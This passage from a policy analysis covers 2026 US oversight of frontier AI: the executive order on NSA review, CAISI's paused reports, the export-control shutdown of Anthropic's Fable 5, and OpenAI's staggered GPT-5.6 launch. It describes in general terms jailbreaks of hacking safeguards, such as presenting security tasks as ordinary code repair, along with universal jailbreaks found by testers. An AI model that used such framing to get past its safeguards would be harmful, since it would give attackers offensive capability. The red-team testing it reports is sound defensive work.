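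*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) reported that Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk had all spoken with Trump since the previous evening. The industry was not united, however. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026), Sacks reportedly argued that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow, and that developers were already cooperating, as Anthropic had over Mythos and others had by signing with CAISI.

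The first argument has some force, because a rival may launch a better model during a 90-day wait. But a company in a hurry could decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. In the second argument, Sacks was in effect using the companies' voluntary cooperation as a reason not to write rules for the officials they briefed. Cooperation gives officials access to models, but without a formal process nobody outside knows which agency should test them, by what standard or for how long.

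### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. The order replaced the draft's 90-day window with one of "up to 30 days", but the two periods end at different points. The draft's window would have run until public release, while the order's runs until the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". If those partners are then the only ones with access for 60 days, the public could still wait 90 days, as under the draft.

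Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, describes how a review would work. Officials first develop the classified tests and set the threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model still in development crosses that threshold. If the NSA director decides that it does, the developer can give the government early access under agreed rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The developer and the government then work together to choose the trusted partners, which could be banks, software companies or power grid operators.

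The threshold concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI and UK AISI had been testing for biological dangers for years, but the order reflects the danger that had alarmed officials in April more than the full range they knew about.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing means an agency can't cite Section 3 as its authority to block a launch. But Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, and the Commerce Department relied on one of them, export control, ten days later.

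The order does not penalize companies that decline to take part. However, they could find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners for other companies' models, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, which advises clients of the law firm Skadden.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

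The order also addressed a problem Mythos had created for defenders. By June the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and patching them had become harder than finding them. If 50 companies scan the same free software library, the few volunteers who maintain it may receive 50 reports of the same bug. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws were real and decide which to fix first.

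The White House launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that take part voluntarily. The White House (2026) announced that the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws, but did not say how many it had received or how many had been fixed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget. The clearinghouse also can't force anyone to install a patch, according to The Next Web's *The White House’s Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws*.

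The order names the NSA among the agencies to be consulted in forming the clearinghouse but contains no rule on whether the agency may use a reported flaw before a fix is ready. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process exists to settle such questions for flaws that agencies discover, but the order doesn't mention it. Before reporting a flaw in its own product, a company would presumably want to know whether the NSA may use it this way.

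### How CAISI lost its public role

In early May, CAISI was the government's main contact for AI testing. Under the June order, the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only advises on the review's design. The order lists the officials whom the NSA director must consult before deciding which models are covered, and neither CAISI nor NIST is among them.

A week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order had assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The previous week, OpenAI had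 called on the government to strengthen CAISI. The White House told the Journal that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

The offices taking over also had problems. Cairncross had acknowledged at his confirmation hearing that he had no technical background in cybersecurity, and his head of policy was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that he thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought he was acting too slowly. At CAISI, Fall's predecessor, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, had reportedly been forced out after four days. The NSA had far more technical staff than any of these offices, which is a fair reason to involve it but doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing.

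Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and called its expertise "critical", but asked them to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in its models. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

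### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. Criminals could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking which model to steal or jailbreak, and which kinds of network it defeats. If the test questions became public, developers could train their models on them, and later scores would mean little. A developer that knew the exact threshold could build a model to fall just below it and avoid review. In mid-April, 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026).

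These reasons apply to methods, thresholds and unpatched flaws. They are much weaker for a general finding about what a model can do, such as the one UK AISI published about Mythos within days of the announcement, while the model was still restricted. The reasons are weaker still for the DeepSeek reports Budd mentioned, because anyone can download and test DeepSeek's models. Such a report tells an attacker little he couldn't find out himself, but a company choosing a model may learn from it that it should pick another.

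Anthropic had already shown one way to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret without staying completely silent. For many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents, and promised the details once a fix was in place. Anyone can then check the later document against the code to confirm that Anthropic did not change it. CAISI could do something similar by naming the model and test date, publishing a hash of the full report, and releasing the report when it was no longer dangerous. It might still need to delay naming a model that its developer had not announced.

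Secrecy also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The NSA's loss of its hacking tools in 2016 shows that even an agency built to keep secrets can fail to protect them. Outsiders can't judge how well an agency is protecting information if they don't know what it holds.

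### The NSA as tester and user

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive hacking. Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its staff and adapt the model, according to TechSpot's account of the story. The NSA had first used Mythos on its own systems, then to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, and had then begun to explore offensive uses, as summarized in TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. It was unclear whether the model or the engineers had been involved in live operations. Neither organization had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

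If the report is right, the NSA both judges models for hacking ability and wants to use that ability. A flaw that Mythos finds in Windows is useful to the NSA only until Microsoft fixes it, and Microsoft was a Glasswing partner using the same model to find and fix flaws. Each new company that gets a powerful model early may fix flaws that the NSA would like to leave unfixed. Yet under the order, the NSA can have the model for up to 30 days before those companies do, and the government helps choose which companies get it next.

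The April dispute gives some reason to take this seriously. Officials opposed giving Mythos to more defenders partly because they wanted enough computing power for the government, and The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* suggested that officials saw these defenders as competing with the NSA. But the White House raised the objection, and there is no direct evidence that the NSA asked for it or has distorted any judgment about a model.

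The NSA's experience breaking into networks should help it recognize a dangerous hacking tool. The agency also has to protect government systems, and its two jobs can call for the same action. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov/FCW that if the government exploits a flaw in an adversary's network, "we're going to have to be able to defend against it" at home. She expected "a real equity conversation" about how to balance the two. But when the two conflict, there is no guarantee that the agency will put defense first, as its five years of keeping EternalBlue secret suggest.

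The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest for Anthropic. Its engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA, which would decide whether the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI was a covered frontier model. Anthropic might learn how the agency thinks about the threshold, and the NSA might hesitate to make trouble for a supplier it relied on. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. That gives the NSA more reason to stay on good terms with every company whose models it judges.

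Officials could reduce the conflict without removing the NSA from the process. The order requires "use" restrictions on the models developers hand over, so the agencies could have barred anyone from moving a model from testing into operations during the 30 days. They could also have given the decision to a part of the NSA with no role in hacking, much as the 2010 policy on software flaws put the agency's defensive directorate in charge of the paperwork and told it to stay neutral. The order contains neither protection. It requires the NSA director to consult the head of CISA, but in April the NSA was already using Mythos while CISA could not try it.

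## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Seven days after President Trump signed the executive order on AI, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards meant to make it fit for public use. American and British testers had attacked those safeguards before the release. Three days after the launch, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model until then.

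### Tests and warnings before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with its safeguards against hacking lifted, only to the companies in Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that screened for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

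In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing, so a longer round might have produced one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

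A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government several times that it planned to launch on June 9, and that the government did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Other sources said officials had made clear that this launch would be the first test case for the executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, the test had no set criteria for passing, since agencies had until August to work out the order's detailed framework. Seven days was also too short for the 30-day early access that the order described.

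*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Some news accounts named the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which denied any link with China.

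### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers found that they could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a security task as ordinary code repair, and Amazon told Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

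On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

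At 1 p.m. on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to an Anthropic source. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could do the same with other models.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Americans could still use the models in theory, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

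### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. Meanwhile, *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories argued that defenders were losing a good tool while Chinese models kept improving.

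The talks resumed, with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown meeting Lutnick. Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to people familiar with the talks cited in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations listed in an annex to a new letter. The annex listed more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier that month.

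Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model, because they could approve each recipient of Mythos 5 but not each member of the public using Fable 5. The June 26 letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees work with Mythos 5 again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of recipients "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

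Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic did not restore Mythos 5 to all its earlier partners at once. It was still coordinating with the government on which domestic and foreign organizations should get access, although it no longer needed a license to serve them.

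### The administration's account and Anthropic's

The administration's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and David Sacks, while Anthropic's comes from its public statements and from unnamed sources close to the company.

| Point in dispute | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up Mythos-level hacking abilities; Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon" | It was a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities |
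| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It refused to fix the flaw or pull the model | It never refused to fix anything |
| What did officials tell the company? | They spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday | They set a 90-minute deadline without details, and later gave only verbal evidence |
| Could officials reach Amodei? | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

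Outsiders can't determine how serious the flaw was without Amazon's report, which was not public when the dispute began. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code with flaws they had planted, and that it took several manual steps to turn the model's repairs into scripts that tested them. She considered this normal defensive work. Moussouris is well qualified and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but Anthropic chose her to read the report. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", but this does not address what she wrote about the report.

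Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. This is the best evidence for the company's side, because it is specific and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The signers of the open letter also argued that other models could review code in this way, though most had not seen the report.

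But the comparison mostly shows that the flaws in Amazon's tests were easy to find. Officials had reason to ask instead whether the same technique would let someone use Fable 5 to find flaws that no weaker model could. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its account describes no attempt to use it on harder software.

Anthropic's description of the flaw also changed. On June 12 the company said only that the technique had identified vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and the company called the work routine and defensive. But in a later post about the classifiers, it listed exploit development among the requests it expected Fable 5 to block. The administration was therefore right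 that a safeguard had failed, even if an attacker would have gained little from the failure.

Officials may have had stronger evidence than Amazon's report. They told Fox Business that the five other companies had also found a workaround. Six independent discoveries would suggest a more serious problem. But neither Fox Business nor Axios named the five companies, and Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

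The dispute over the refusal is partly about what officials asked for. Anthropic kept the models online past the deadline, and Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic therefore declined to pull the model, at least at first, but it may still have been willing to repair it. It had 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The repair eventually took more than two weeks, so Anthropic could realistically only withdraw the model or pause access while it worked on the fix. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough to avoid the order.

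Anthropic's complaint about the lack of written details is well supported. In the letter, which Bloomberg obtained, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI evaluated Amazon's finding before the letter went out, it had about a day to do so.

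### Other possible motives

Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists two other explanations people gave for the order: the South Korean firm's access to Mythos and the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An official gave Axios another reason: models at the level of Mythos should not be released until the government had strengthened its own defenses. On that view, the model was too dangerous to release even with working safeguards.

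The jailbreak explanation best fits how the dispute ended. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic built a filter against Amazon's technique, while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stayed in place. Government networks seem unlikely to have become much safer in 18 days. Concern about foreign access may also have played a part, since American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first. The NSA's earlier push for controls suggests that Amazon's report gave some officials an opportunity to take a step they already favored.

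### How an export rule took a chatbot offline

Commerce runs its export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a rule and invites comments before restricting something new. Commerce can skip those steps by sending an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. Kessler testified that such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licenses. He confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review.

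These letters usually restrict sales to particular customers. Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. He applied it to people from allied countries too, and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is closer to what Commerce was doing because it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

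The order applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a German engineer in Ohio, the law treats this as an export to Germany. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign. Anthropic therefore had to get a license even for some of its own researchers, possibly including people it needed to fix the flaw.

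Whether using a model over the internet is an export at all is much less clear. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- **The model's weights.** These fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not single out any kind of answer.
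- **Any use of the model.** This is what the letter restricted, and it is the hardest to defend.

Harvard Law Review sets out the case against the third reading. BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct the source code from it with much effort. By the same reasoning, a chat session probably shouldn't count as a deemed export just because the answers could be used to copy the model.

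In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. This suggests that members thought existing law did not already cover such use, though legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

Two lawyers who studied the order, Rozenshtein and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, doubted that the law covers ordinary use of a model over the internet. They differed mainly in tone. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) told the firm's clients that the government had extended controls to providing access to models, and warned that cloud companies also faced uncertainty. Anthropic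 took the models down within hours, so Commerce did not have to defend its interpretation of the law in court.

### The new filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to detect the technique Amazon's researchers had used. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

That figure covers only one known jailbreak technique, and repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to catch the user.

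Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier wrongly flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Moussouris had predicted this trade-off in June, when she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. In a later post, Luta Security argued that the controls had not slowed attackers, who could use foreign models and ones with freely downloadable weights. Anthropic seems to have accepted part of the criticism. When it released Claude Opus 5, a model much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, it kept Fable 5's safeguards but relaxed the block on work with vulnerabilities in source code.

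Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which were supposedly too weak for Fable 5 to stay online. They may still have thought the new ones were a needed improvement. CAISI's public reports are reportedly paused, so readers have only Anthropic's summary of its view.

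### Four commitments and who could enforce them

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when it announced Fable 5's return:

- to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests
- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, share the new safeguards for testing and take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws
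- to set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it
- to work toward a shared, voluntary security and testing standard for all leading developers

The first goes beyond the 2023 White House commitments, which did not promise governments any access before release. But Anthropic did not set a minimum number of days for the tests, say who decides whether a model is advanced enough to qualify, or promise to delay a launch if officials found a problem.

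Nothing in the announcement lets anyone enforce these commitments or require Anthropic to keep the new classifier, and Lutnick published no such requirement when he withdrew the controls. He wrote in his June 26 letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but Axios found no further explanation in the letter. There may be private terms. Fox Business reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

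From June 12 to June 30, the license requirement exposed Anthropic to criminal and civil penalties if it served foreign nationals without permission, and from June 26 the annex determined who could have Mythos 5. On the scale of effects, the filter rates grade 2, a technical fix, and Anthropic made it while under a legal order, which rates grade 4. The tests before the launch rate only grade 1, information shared, because neither Anthropic nor the testers have linked a particular change in Fable 5 to the tests.

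Commerce could also send another letter. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that the industry had now seen that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the process in the executive order. A developer that breaks a voluntary promise might therefore face an export order, although the legal basis would be export law, not the promise.

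### Why testing did not protect the launch

Kessler's answer implies that a company can avoid such an order by cooperating. Anthropic had cooperated a good deal, by letting government testers attack the model's safeguards and by announcing the launch date in advance, and it still had to withdraw the model three days after release. No official had promised that passing the tests would protect Fable 5. The testers had no power to approve a model, and the officials who stopped Fable 5 did not need their agreement.

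More testing might not have helped. If the government's testers never tried anything like Amazon's technique, a longer test could have caught it. But they may have seen Fable 5 repair flawed code and thought this harmless, as Moussouris did. In that case, the disagreement was over how much a jailbreak matters, and more testing would not have resolved it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made a similar criticism, calling the order arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release.

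After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on four factors: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever its other ratings.

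Amazon's technique would presumably score 0 under that rule if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. The rule is sensible, since blocking one model achieves little when many others can do the same thing. Anthropic had made the same argument against the order. Officials who worry about what a jailbreak might reveal in harder software could reasonably want a different rule, and the draft doesn't bind them to this one.

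## GPT-5.6 and later releases, June to December 2026

While Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Fable 5, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its strongest model, GPT-5.6, which was due for public release on June 26, 2026. Although no agency ordered it to do so, OpenAI first gave the model to about 20 companies that the government had approved, then released it to the public on July 9. Critics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system for AI models, while the White House maintained that developers alone decide when to release them.

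### A month of briefings, then a request

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Axios reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the launch, and that Altman met with the White House in early June. A source told Axios that this work began before Anthropic shut down Fable 5. If so, fear of a similar order can't explain why OpenAI started briefing the government, though it could explain why the company accepted the limits that officials later asked for.

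The request came from ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the number to around 20.

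On June 24, two days before the launch, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose letter had taken Fable 5 offline 12 days earlier. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites an unnamed source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. That sounds more like a warning than a request, but it comes from only one source, and Axios does not report that anyone threatened OpenAI with export controls.

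OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. In its launch post, the company wrote that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending computer networks. Altman told employees much the same in a memo. OpenAI also said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so its objection was mainly to negotiating each launch from scratch, not to testing itself.

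Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. According to Quartz, Altman said in his memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it supplied names and the government gave feedback. All three descriptions fit an arrangement that let officials reject customers. But neither Axios nor Roytburg and Nolan identify a company that officials rejected, so it is unclear whether they ever rejected any.

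### How dangerous GPT-5.6 was

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that it would treat any model of that caliber the same way. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find flaws in software.

Some test results support the comparison with Mythos. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser component into a working attack. UK AISI, which had early access to Sol, tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, according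 to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). UK AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it was already inside and someone had told it to attack.

Other results suggest that Sol was a modest step beyond GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. Irregular, a private security lab, judged Sol's hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. In Irregular's hardest set of tests, which asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10 percent) and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205 (about 5 percent). GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found. OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cyber risk but not "Critical", its top level, because the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits in well-defended software but did not build a complete attack on its own.

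The officials' concern was therefore reasonable, but the evidence was weaker than it had been for Mythos, which had written many working exploits. Whether the two-week delay was proportionate depends on the model used for comparison. The delay held back a moderate increase in ability over GPT-5.5, but it was consistent with how officials had treated Mythos. Agencies had not yet finished defining the June order's threshold, so nobody could have designated GPT-5.6 a covered frontier model.

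### A clearance the White House denied giving

CAISI tested the model further after the limited launch. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead, and late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. In the meantime it was expanding preview access worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

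A White House official disputed that the government approves releases. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause in the June order that rules out mandatory licensing.

That is an accurate reading of the order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reported wish for every relevant agency to have approved the model. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI was under no legal order, and the official could fairly say that the company had chosen to go along with a reasonable request. But the denial does not explain why OpenAI, which was free to choose its own date and wanted June 26, waited until July 9.

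The extra testing doesn't seem to have changed the schedule. Before the preview began, Altman told employees he hoped to release GPT-5.6 "a couple of weeks later", and the public launch came after 13 days. OpenAI also said at the start that officials supported a broader launch if the additional tests raised no concerns. Perhaps CAISI found nothing serious, or OpenAI fixed the problems in time. The Axios report on the clearance doesn't describe any findings.

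### What changed during the 13 days

OpenAI published two versions of its system card, one for each launch, and comparing them gives some idea of what the delay accomplished. Some improvements were made too early for the delay to have caused them. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), dated June 26, already reported that OpenAI's automated search had found a universal jailbreak that let Sol complete 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and that further fixes had reduced that rate to zero.

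In OpenAI's own tests, the system that monitors conversations for dangerous hacking requests caught 81.6 percent of high-risk cyber material in June and 80.6 percent in July. It got slightly better at detecting dangerous prompts and slightly worse at detecting dangerous answers. The tests may not have included the newest jailbreaks, so OpenAI could have fixed particular vulnerabilities without changing the overall rate.

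At the start of the July card, OpenAI also added that it was taking "a more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tightened the safeguards during the preview or was describing ones already in place on June 26.

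The delay had a clearer benefit for tests by private companies. Four outside firms got access on June 3 and looked for universal jailbreaks for more than a month, so they were still testing in early July, about a week after OpenAI's planned open launch. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before July 9, so the delay let it finish these repairs before the public had the model. Without the delay, OpenAI could have made the later repairs after launch, as it does for jailbreaks found in released products, but attackers could have exploited the flaws first.

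UK AISI produced the most worrying results. It attacked the safeguards in several rounds. OpenAI strengthened them between rounds, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking every time, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks reported, a weaker claim than it made about the private firms' findings. UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

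This is better evidence of a fix before release than the 2025 cases offer, because OpenAI says the work took place before the public launch. It doesn't show that the American request led to the fix. OpenAI gives no dates for the British rounds, and some may have taken place before June 26. The June card's section on safeguards doesn't mention those rounds, but that doesn't establish that they came later, because the section also omits the private firms, which had been at work since June 3.

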